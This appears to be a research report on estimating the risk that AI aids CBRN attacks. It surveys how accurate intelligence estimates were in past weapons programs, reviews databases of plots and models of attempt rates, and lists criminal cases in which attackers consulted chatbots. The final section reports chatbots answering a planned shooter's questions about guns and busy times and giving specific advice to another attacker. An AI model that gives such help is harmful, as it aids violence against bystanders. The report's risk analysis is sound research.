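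There is some evidence that attackers switch methods to suit their opportunities. Treverton argues that terrorists "shape themselves to our vulnerabilities". His example is the September 11 hijackers, who chose airplanes because they had found gaps in aviation security. But al-Qaeda already wanted to attack the United States, so the example shows that opportunity affects the choice of method and gives no reason to think that it turns peaceful people into attackers.

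Iran's history gives some evidence against the stronger claim. By the American account, Ali Khamenei refused to restart the weapons program for more than twenty years while the country became much better at enriching uranium. Opinion in Tehran then moved furthest toward a bomb after bombing destroyed much of that capacity. But Gabbard reported in March 2025 that an old taboo on publicly discussing nuclear weapons had weakened over the previous year, when the uranium stockpile was growing quickly. The larger stockpile may have encouraged advocates of a bomb, or the conflict with Israel may have caused both changes.

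Intent can also affect capability, since governments build up capability because they want to use it or threaten to. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, combined the two in a single model of rival states because he thought each should strongly affect the other. Such a model can show what would follow if they did, but not how strongly a chatbot would affect a lonely chemist's intent.

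If people who would have used guns or bombs switch to CBRN weapons, the rate of attempted CBRN attacks rises even if the number of people who want to kill stays the same. An estimate of AI misuse risk should then subtract the harm those people would have done with guns or bombs. The subtraction hardly matters for an epidemic that could kill millions, but it could cancel most of the added harm from a small chemical attack.

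## How often has secret intelligence on weapons programs been right?

Nobody can give a percentage, because outsiders can check secret intelligence only when a defector talks, a regime falls or a government lets inspectors in. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed in 2004 after American forces failed to find the weapons they expected in Iraq, called such chances "all too rare". In the cases outsiders could check, intelligence agencies usually knew that a state was interested in a weapon but often misjudged its progress, with some estimates much too low and others much too high.

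### The Soviet biological program

American agencies suspected a Soviet biological weapons program for years before they understood its size. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them, but American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the American officials were right.

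Western governments knew much less about Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union built up from the mid-1970s and passed off as civilian. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how this changed in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. Wright (2001), in the Guardian obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, wrote that Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians. He also told the British that the network was developing genetically engineered pathogens.

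Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. Alibek had some reason to exaggerate, since he had a frightening story to sell, but his account and Pasechnik's both describe an enormous program.

The agencies were therefore wrong mainly about capability. They were right that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty, and Washington had said so publicly in the 1980s. The defectors also knew more about the laboratories than about intent, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know how the Soviet leadership planned to use the weapons.

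The size of the agencies' error is hard to judge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, historians have learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records, and an unknown number of CIA reports on the program are still secret. The historians also found that in the late 1960s the United States had secretly fed Moscow false hints of a hidden American biological program, and they think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never gave up such weapons. If so, Moscow also misjudged its adversary, which gave it another reason to continue its own program.

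### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. After the war, defectors and other sources revealed a program far more advanced than any intelligence service had estimated.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) explains that this surprise influenced analysts for more than a decade. Iraq had fooled them once, so they tended to interpret missing evidence as successful concealment. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but admitted they did not know whether Iraq had started.

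By October 2002 most agencies thought it had. The table compares their joint estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), with what the Iraq Survey Group found. The CIA and the Defense Department set up this group after the invasion to search for the weapons. Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* dates its work from May 2003 to September 2004.

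| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its program and could probably make a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | No evidence that Iraq tried to rebuild the program after 1991 |
| Biological | A program larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War, with mobile production units | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile units |
| Chemical | Renewed production and probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
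| Missiles | Ranges beyond the United Nations limit | Correct |

Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told senators in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

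Nearly all the information on the mobile biological units came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The Defense Department officers who distributed his reports never tried to verify them. The WMD Commission found that analysts discounted early signs that he was unstable and trusted him because his story fitted what they already believed. New doubts arose after October 2002, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who described the mobile units to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

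The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. But Iraq already used tubes of the same size and material in rockets, which it had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. If they treated a denial as further evidence of a nuclear program, nothing Iraq said could have changed their minds.

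Some officials judged the tubes correctly at the time. In a dissent printed with the estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau said the tubes were most likely meant for artillery rockets and that the evidence for a restarted nuclear program was inadequate. The Energy Department's experts also thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, although their department agreed that Iraq had restarted the program. Anyone with the full classified text could see that technical specialists doubted one of the main pieces of evidence.

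Three days after the agencies finished the estimate, the CIA released an unclassified paper that gave the public a less complete account. In *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the key judgments in the two documents were almost identical. But it criticized the CIA for dropping caveats from the public version, which made the judgments look firmer than they were.

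The 2002 intelligence failure on Iraq mainly concerned capability. The agencies were partly right about intent. The Iraq Survey Group's key findings, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*, include evidence that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the knowledge his nuclear scientists had gained. Analysts assumed that a dictator who wanted such weapons, and had hidden them before, must still have them. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy the stocks.

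The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, judged that before 2002 the agencies were generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear program but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that they had not allowed for old stocks deteriorating. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments, but its mandate did not cover how the administration used the intelligence.

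### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Foreign intelligence agencies barely noticed Aum Shinrikyo before March 1995, when its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had recruited thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, kept an office in New York, and had already killed people with sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Japanese police had found traces linked to sarin near one of the cult's compounds and were preparing a raid when the cult attacked the subway.

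US Senate investigators, who held hearings on the cult later that year, found that American agencies had not considered it a threat before the subway attack. A CIA official told senators he saw little appetite for having his agency investigate religious groups around the world. The agencies had therefore made no real estimate of the cult's capability or intent. A list of known threat actors would have left out the cult, which carried out the deadliest chemical terrorist attack of the decade.

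Analysts watched al-Qaeda but missed most of its biological work. Before the American invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, they believed the group had trained in crude methods of making toxins and had "probably" acquired a small amount of a much more dangerous agent. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of al-Qaeda (2005) calls it only "Agent X", but other official accounts suggest it was anthrax. The 9/11 Commission reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree, spent several months trying to grow anthrax for al-Qaeda in a laboratory near Kandahar airport.

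Documents, prisoners and abandoned sites then showed that al-Qaeda had run an organized program for two years at several locations, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. A counterterrorism official told the WMD Commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the program's size and might still not have understood it without a couple of pieces of paper found in Afghanistan. Some reports suggest that the group isolated the agent, but the commission did not consider the reports' reliability settled.

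Before the invasion, the agencies were right that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with these weapons, but they underestimated how much research it was doing and how committed it was. This matters for estimates of AI misuse because a group that already has premises, equipment and trained people but has not solved the last technical problems could gain a great deal from outside help.

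Analysts also correctly concluded that al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapon, but the WMD Commission found that they had no hard data. They had not tested their assumptions or analyzed in depth what the group could do, so this success is weak evidence that their next conclusion would be correct. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had nuclear and chemical weapons, and the CIA responded with an assessment that al-Qaeda might be able to develop a crude nuclear device. By May 2002 American experts still had no credible information that it had obtained a weapon or the material for one.

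### Libya's purchases and Syria's reactor

Agencies did much better with the network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, who sold centrifuge technology and weapons designs abroad. The British Iraq Inquiry found that by early 2000 agencies knew from intelligence that he was at the center of an international operation. American and British agencies penetrated the network and traced shipments to Libya, which helped them intercept the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts there, in 2003. In December that year Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and let inspectors in.

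The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Libya (2005) judges the intelligence on the country's weapons programs mostly a success. The inspections let outsiders compare the agencies' earlier estimates with what Libya had.

| Subject | Estimate before 2003 | What Libya declared or inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment and materials | Centrifuge technology and uranium for enrichment | Mostly as estimated |
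| Earliest date for a warhead | 2007 | Unrealistic |
| Mustard agent | About 100 tonnes at most | About 24 tonnes |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions |
| Biological program | A wish for one and at least small-scale research | Unconfirmed |

The agencies knew what Libya had bought but overestimated what its engineers could do with it. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a warhead in 2015 at the earliest, but two years later new intelligence led them to move that date up to 2007. The commission concluded that analysts had equated buying parts with being able to build a weapon. An estimate of AI uplift depends on how well a program can use such parts, so purchase records alone would give a misleading baseline.

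Even in the successful case, the agencies uncovered Khan's whole network long after he had begun selling to Iran in the 1980s. Israel reportedly failed to spot Libya's purchases from the network, reviewed its intelligence on the region as a result, and then discovered that Syria was building a reactor.

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials reached the same conclusion. By 2001 they had evidence that North Korean nuclear officials were working with Syria. In 2005 they learned of a project in the east of the country, and satellite images revealed a large building near the Euphrates. Syria had disguised its shape with false walls and a roof, so nobody could tell from above what it was for. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside the building. They matched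 the windows and other openings in the photographs to the satellite images and identified the building as a reactor very similar to one in North Korea. Israel bombed it that September, shortly before it could have started operating.

The officials gave a different level of confidence for each part of their conclusion:

| Claim | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
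| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for years | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| Syria wanted the reactor for a weapons program | Low |

They believed the last claim because they could see no other use for the plutonium the reactor would produce. They had low confidence in it because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no sign of work on a warhead.

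According to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, some outsiders were skeptical at first, including Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel bombed the building and Syria demolished what remained, so international inspectors never examined it intact. The evidence of Syria's capability was strong, but analysts inferred its intent from the reactor's design.

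### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The Department of Homeland Security tried to turn such judgments into probabilities. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess the biological threat regularly, and it completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, according to the National Research Council. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them.

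It used an event tree, which divides an attack into successive steps, such as whether a group tries, which agent it chooses, whether it can produce the agent and whether the police stop it. Experts, including some from the intelligence agencies, estimated the probability of each outcome at many of these steps. A computer multiplied the probabilities along every path, combined the result with the estimated casualties, and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

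Suppose a group has a 20% chance of attempting a biological attack in a given year, a 60% chance of choosing agent A if it does, and a 10% chance of carrying the attack through. The probability of a completed attack with agent A is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.2%. If that attack would kill 10,000 people, it adds 120 expected deaths a year. The group has a 40% chance of choosing agent B instead, which would kill 5,000. With the same 10% chance of completion, that adds 40 expected deaths a year, for a total of 160.

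The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) severely criticizes the approach. The reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were needlessly complicated, and far more detail than the data could support. They also objected that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, an objection Brown and Cox also raised three years later.

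In the invented example, this could mislead an official. Suppose the government stockpiles a vaccine that prevents 90% of the deaths from agent A. The event tree still gives the group a 60% chance of choosing A, so expected deaths fall from 160 a year to 52 (12 from A and 40 from B), and the vaccine appears to save 108 lives a year. But if the group hears about the vaccine and always chooses B, expected deaths are 0.2 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 100 a year. The vaccine then saves only 60 lives a year, and the event tree overstates its value by 80%.

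Modeling the attackers as people who choose their best option would correct this error, but the analyst would then need adversary intelligence on what the attackers want, which agents they can obtain and what they have heard about the defenses. Assuming perfect planning could also make a badly organized group look more dangerous than it is.

The Department of Homeland Security (2008) promised to include the reviewers' credible recommendations in later editions. It produced further assessments in 2008 and 2010, along with similar ones for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Because the results are classified, outsiders can't easily tell how much it changed its treatment of terrorists' choices.

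The department could draw on secret reporting and intelligence analysts, but it still had to ask experts how likely attacks were. Classified access made its guesses about the attempt rate better informed, but didn't allow it to measure the rate. An AI company that received the same reports would face the same problem.

### How far to trust the agencies

The public record probably makes the agencies look worse than they are. Failures prompt inquiries, while governments often hide successes to protect sources. The WMD Commission's *Overview* stresses that the intelligence failures on Iraq were not typical of all the agencies' work and mentions successes that remain highly classified.

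The public record can be badly distorted when failures are revealed more often than successes. Suppose agencies make 100 judgments and get 80 right. Inquiries expose 15 of the 20 mistakes, but governments reveal only five of the 80 successes. The public then sees 15 failures in 20 cases, so agencies that are right 80% of the time appear to be wrong 75% of the time. But some failures stay hidden too. Aum Shinrikyo became known because it attacked, while a group that tried to make a weapon and gave up might never appear in any inquiry.

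The known cases are too few and too varied to produce an accuracy rate, but they show that agencies have done best on nuclear programs, especially when they had sources inside a supply network or photographs from inside a building. They have done worst on biological programs and on groups they were not watching. The problems extended beyond Iraq, and The Washington Times (2005) reported the commission's finding that agencies knew "disturbingly little" about some of the most dangerous weapons programs, including those of Iran and North Korea.

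A classified judgment should therefore change an estimate without settling it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a biological weapons program, then learns that an intelligence agency believes it does. If the agency would reach that view in 80% of cases where a program exists and in 30% of cases where none does, the chance rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.21), or about 53%. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 30%, the chance would rise to about 77%. Both false-alarm rates are invented, because nobody has checked enough cases to measure the real one.

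The evidence and dissents behind an intelligence estimate can be more useful than its conclusion. In 2002, a reader who saw only the main judgment would have greatly overestimated Iraq's chance of getting a bomb, but the State Department's objections gave good reason to doubt that judgment. In the Syrian case, a reader told only that the agencies believed there was a weapons program would not have known that their confidence was low.

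## What do public records show about groups and individuals who sought these weapons?

Public records show several hundred plots and attacks with chemical weapons since 1990, far fewer with biological weapons, and almost no serious attempts to start an epidemic. The recorded chemical attacks are enough to estimate a rough yearly rate. The records contain too few attempts to start an epidemic to do the same, so analysts estimate that rate from indirect evidence, and their candidate figures differ by a factor of millions.

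### What the databases count

The largest public collection of such cases is the CBRN event database kept by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It records deliberate acts by ideologically motivated people or groups acting independently of a state, including plots that never reached an attack. Righetti, using an earlier edition, cites 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, 263 of them successful. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) gives newer totals of 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Binder's team collected events only up to June 2024, and an early 2026 copy of START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* shows no update after December 2024.

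Binder's tables count an event as a success if it reached an attack or attempted attack, and Righetti's 45% success rate probably uses the same definition. This definition includes a chemical release that harms nobody but excludes a plot that ends when police arrest someone with a finished weapon. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people who want a weapon get one.

Chemical agents account for 83.5% of the attacks, or about seven a year. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Events of all kinds have become rarer since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Aum Shinrikyo accounts for a peak in attacks in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and Islamic State for a third from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all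 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk in a country at peace.

Because the database requires an ideological motive, it leaves out most ordinary crime, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at American presidents since 2012. START has begun a separate database of criminal cases, which so far has 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Binder reports that 12 individuals in START's records each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, 203 in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. An AI system could help a poisoner regardless of motive, so an attempt rate based only on ideological cases would be too low for an estimate of AI misuse.

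Two older collections have other gaps. W. Seth Carus's catalog of bioterrorism and biocrimes covers only biological agents. Righetti counts 14 twentieth-century cases in it of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. The Global Terrorism Database covers violence of every kind. Its definition of terrorism, quoted in START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook*, requires threatened or actual violence, so the database may omit plots that police foiled or the plotters abandoned. Different organizations also collected its data in different periods, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), which makes long-term trends harder to interpret.

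START's *August News* reports that terrorist plots of all kinds in the United States rose from 235 in 2024 to 332 in 2025. The CBRN database ends too early to show whether CBRN plots also rose. The Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the dataset of American plots in March 2025, according to HSToday's *T2V Terrorism and Targeted Violence Project Terminated* (2025), and START now sells it to academic users.

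### Jihadist groups

Islamist actors account for 199 of the 593 events and 70 of the attacks, more than actors of any other ideology. The database contains little recent activity by them. All the attacks Binder lists since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia, so none were in Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

The previous wave came from Islamic State as it expanded its operations abroad. The database records 36 plots between 2015 and 2020 that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped. In 2017 Islamic State directed a cell in Sydney that planned a chemical attack, dropped it in favor of hiding a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to a chemical attack when the bomb plot failed. Police then intervened. The case is good evidence of lasting interest in chemical weapons, but it also shows that the cell cared more about carrying out an attack than about which weapon it used.

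There is much less evidence that these groups wanted a contagious disease. Binder found very little sign of significant biological work by insurgents. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and Islamic State both steered their scientists toward weapons that do not spread between people, such as chemicals and anthrax. His sources include a 2023 report of findings by the United Nations team that investigated Islamic State's crimes in Iraq.

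### Four ways to estimate the attempt rate

Righetti defines an attempt as someone spending at least a month in a given year working seriously on a virus meant to cause an epidemic. Almost nobody is known to have done this, so he compares four kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Main ingredients | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN cases | 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins, 1993 to 2024 | About 0.01, for science graduates |
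| Other rare violence | 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War | About 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs | Americans whose views could justify an epidemic, and the share who might act | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound |
| Forecasting survey | 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters | 1 to 100 for biologists with doctorates and 0.01 to 100 for science graduates, as upper bounds |

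For the first row, he assumes that about half of the 13 had a degree. Dividing 6.5 people by 21 million graduates over 30 years gives about one attempt per 100 million graduates a year. Some of the 13 would never have wanted an epidemic, but other cases probably went unrecorded, and he assumes these errors roughly cancel out. The researcher Rose Hadshar separately counted about 2.5 comparable cases since 1970, or one per 450 million. The only strong case among them was Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large to fit Righetti's definition of a lone attacker.

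For the second row, Righetti looked for similarly extreme but better-documented crimes. Six airline pilots deliberately crashed their planes, or tried to, between 1970 and 2024, which is about one per three million pilots a year. The United States has about one mass shooting per 12 million adults a year. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than either, and he chose assassination plots as the closest match.

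The third row comes from a chain of guesses. Righetti used the size of Reddit forums and the volume of internet searches to estimate how many Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental beliefs that could justify mass death. His median estimate is 330,000 people, including 27,000 who hold an extreme version. He then applied the rates at which jihadist and far-right sympathizers turn to violence, and assumed that between 10% and 50% of those who acted would choose a disease. This gives about one attempt per decade among 210 million adults. The method misses anyone without an ideology, and it surely counts some members of a misanthropy forum who are joking.

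The survey's median answer was that one in 100,000 biologists with doctorates would make an attempt in 2026, which would be one or two attempts among the 150,000 in Righetti's model. He suspects some respondents misread the question, since two answers implied one in a thousand.

The lowest and highest figures in the table differ by a factor of five million. Righetti gave the reference classes more weight than the survey and chose rates for his model of 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Together these rates imply two or three attempts a year, mostly by people with little chance of success.

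One of his inputs looks like a mistake. The main text gives the assassination rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which is the source of the 0.1. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, and must be right, because 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years. The appendix also reaches a best guess of one attempt per billion people a year, or 0.001 per million, for people without expert training. The model uses 30 times that rate for graduates and 10 times that rate for everyone else.

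If both groups had a rate of 0.001 that still doubled with AI, and the doctorate holders kept theirs, AI would raise the yearly chance of an attack about 2.3-fold instead of sevenfold. The added harm would fall from $105 billion a year to roughly $17 billion. Righetti may have wanted a higher rate to allow for unrecorded attempts, which he thinks are numerous.

### The missing ricin cases

Righetti's best evidence for unrecorded attempts concerns ricin, a poison from castor beans. A public list shows about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Multiplying the rate from CBRN cases by thirty would give 0.3 attempts per million graduates a year, which is ten times the rate in his model and the top of his range.

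There are good reasons not to read much into the gap between the specialists' estimate and the list. The specialists estimated how many people intend to use ricin, while the list counts incidents that became public. The specialists also gave no cases that outsiders could check, and the list, which comes from Wikipedia, is weak evidence too. The percentages Binder gives imply that START's criminal database contains about 20 ricin cases, mostly from a single decade, or roughly two a year. Not all of them were American, but this suggests that a careful search of court records and news reports would close part of the gap without secret files.

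Ricin may also be a bad guide to viruses, for which the true undercount could be smaller or larger than thirtyfold. It could be smaller because someone can take an interest in ricin for a weekend, while an attempt to make a virus takes at least a month, so the hidden ricin cases probably include many people who were never serious. But it could also be larger, because a ricin letter usually comes to light when someone opens it, while a person who fails to grow a virus at home and throws everything away leaves nothing to find.

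### What police and intelligence files could add

Police and intelligence agencies hold records of plots that never became public. American police forces sometimes choose not to publicize a case, and according to an FBI report that Righetti cites, they have no duty to tell the federal government about ideologically motivated crimes that state or local officers handled. The FBI may therefore lack a full national count, and compiling one would require gathering cases from many local forces.

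Public records are also incomplete on abandoned plots. Binder knows of 32 such CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. He thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first considered a CBRN weapon, though this is unproven. Seized computers and interrogation records could show how many did.

The files could also show who the plotters were. Righetti needs separate attempt rates for biologists, graduates and everyone else, but START's database of 541 individual actors doesn't record the education of 393 of them. Binder says the most useful official documents, especially the reports that American courts receive before sentencing, are often closed for privacy reasons. A researcher would need a court's permission to read those reports, rather than a security clearance, because they are not intelligence.

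Righetti writes that agencies with private information "may have more options available for reducing uncertainty" about the attempt rate. They could, for example, estimate what share of attempts becomes public by comparing their own cases with the published ones. Suppose that no attempt by any of the 150,000 biologists with doctorates has become public in 20 years, which is three million person-years. If every attempt became public and the true rate were one per million person-years, we would expect three cases, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The lack of cases would then be good evidence that the rate is below one per million, which is lower than the top of Righetti's range for this group. But if only one attempt in ten becomes public, the same lack of cases is compatible with a rate of up to ten per million.

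Public records leave out people nobody noticed. One study that Righetti cites found that lone attackers in the United States went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, and that 80% lasted more than a year. Another found that only 26% revealed specific intentions beforehand. Both studies cover only people who eventually became known, and those who gave up quietly probably revealed even less.

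### Lack of interest or lack of means?

People agree that attempts to start an epidemic are rare, but disagree about whether that is because few want to start one or because few think they can.

The most common explanation, according to Righetti, is that the work is too difficult. Binder's findings offer some support. He finds that violent non-state actors generally lack chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. The plotters who gave up on CBRN weapons and turned to bombs still wanted to kill. On this view, people who already want these weapons would pursue them if a tool made the biology easier. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber who wanted to bring down industrial society, might have tried a virus if modern biology had been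 available to them.

Others answer that most terrorists want attention for a cause, and that a bombing or an assassination gets it with much less work and without spreading a disease among their own supporters. Terrorists can also be wary of untested methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft on September 11 because of its scale and complexity.

They eventually carried out that plan, so a group's early doubts are weak evidence of what it will do. Arguments about supporters also don't apply well to a person acting alone, who may have none. Righetti cites online communities whose members openly welcome the idea of a virus reducing the human population. But a forum post takes a minute to write, so it is little evidence of whether its writer would spend a year in a makeshift laboratory.

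The record of people who already have the skills shows little about how many people want to start an epidemic, because the group is too small. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 biologists could make such a virus today and overcome the practical obstacles, and there is no well-known case of one of them trying to start an epidemic. At the American homicide rate of 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would commit one or two murders of any kind in a year. Very few murderers want to kill strangers by the thousand, so we would expect almost no attempts from this group even if everyone who wanted to make one did.

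The explanation probably differs between actors. For jihadist groups, lack of interest in contagious weapons is a better explanation than difficulty, because they had scientists and money and directed them elsewhere. For lone individuals, the public record doesn't show which explanation is better, and the answer may change with time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and that people with no connection to any group carried out about half of them. Binder recommends more research on why attackers choose or reject CBRN weapons. Abandoned plots would be the most useful cases, if investigators asked the plotters whether they stopped because the work was too hard or because they no longer wanted the result.

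## What do criminal cases reveal about attackers' use of chatbots?

Criminal cases show that some people planning violence ask chatbots for help, mostly with guns, explosives, poisons and logistics. The cases seldom show whether the help made any difference, and none of those below involves a contagious disease.

In November 2026 a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport heard evidence from Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that studies how extremists use technology. The group has counted more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and it links these cases to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* makes the stronger claim that AI "directly assisted" the attackers. AI played some part in the attacks that caused these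 deaths, but some of the attackers would probably have killed without it.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. His notes called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country (Fortune, 2025). He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The local sheriff said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States (MPR News, 2025). Officials did not disclose what ChatGPT told him about explosives (TRT World, *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast*, 2025). As a Special Forces soldier, he probably knew more about explosives than most people,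 so ChatGPT may have added little to what he could already do.

Guy Edward Bartkus died on May 17, 2025, when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that he met Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accuse of supplying him with chemicals, in online forums through a shared belief that people should not have children. The federal complaint says that Bartkus asked an AI chat application how to create the most powerful blast, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*. The Los Angeles Times (2025) dates the question to January, three days before Park came to stay for two weeks. Bartkus also had a partner, materials and a garage to experiment in, and the public evidence doesn't separate their contribution from the chatbot's.

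On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected her account in June 2025 and that staff had reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reported that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months and that it had given her specific advice.

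The table compares these attacks with six other cases. The fifth column is a rough judgment based on the general topics that police or reporters described.

| Date and case | Aim | Help sought | Did the chatbot refuse? | Same from ordinary search? | Had the company noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Las Vegas explosion | A "wake up call" | Explosives, targets, an anonymous phone | Not disclosed | Probably most of it | Unknown |
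| April 2025, Florida State University shooting | To kill people on campus | Guns, past shootings, busy times | No | Probably | Unknown |
| May 2025, Palm Springs bombing | To attack human procreation | Explosives | Unclear | Perhaps partly | Unknown |
| May 2025, school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland | To attack a school | A map of the school | Allegedly not | Probably | Unknown |
| Summer 2025, alleged poisoning in North Carolina | Allegedly to harm a husband | Drugs and plant poisons | Allegedly not | Toxicity yes, concealment less easily | Banned the user, timing unclear |
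| November 2025, attack near the Red Fort, Delhi | Terrorism linked to al-Qaeda | Explosives | Unclear | Partly, since the attacker also used YouTube | Unknown |
| February 2026, Tumbler Ridge shooting | To kill relatives and people at a school | Mass violence | Reportedly not | Unclear | Yes, but did not tell police |
| March to May 2026, threats in Florida | To kill an ex-girlfriend | Talked through his plans | Police lacked the replies | No specific help reported | Yes, told the FBI |
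| 2026, threats in Espírito Santo, Brazil | Allegedly to kill his son and attack police | Talked through his plans | Replies reportedly missing | No specific help reported | Yes, told the FBI |

The Florida State case has the most detailed record. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examined a year of the accused student's conversations, in which he sent more than 6,600 messages. ChatGPT often suggested crisis hotlines when he expressed despair. But on the morning of the attack, it answered all 19 of his questions about guns and mass shootings, then told him when the student union was busiest. He has pleaded not guilty. Many of these questions would look harmless coming from a hunter or a new student, and the danger was visible mainly when they were read in sequence.

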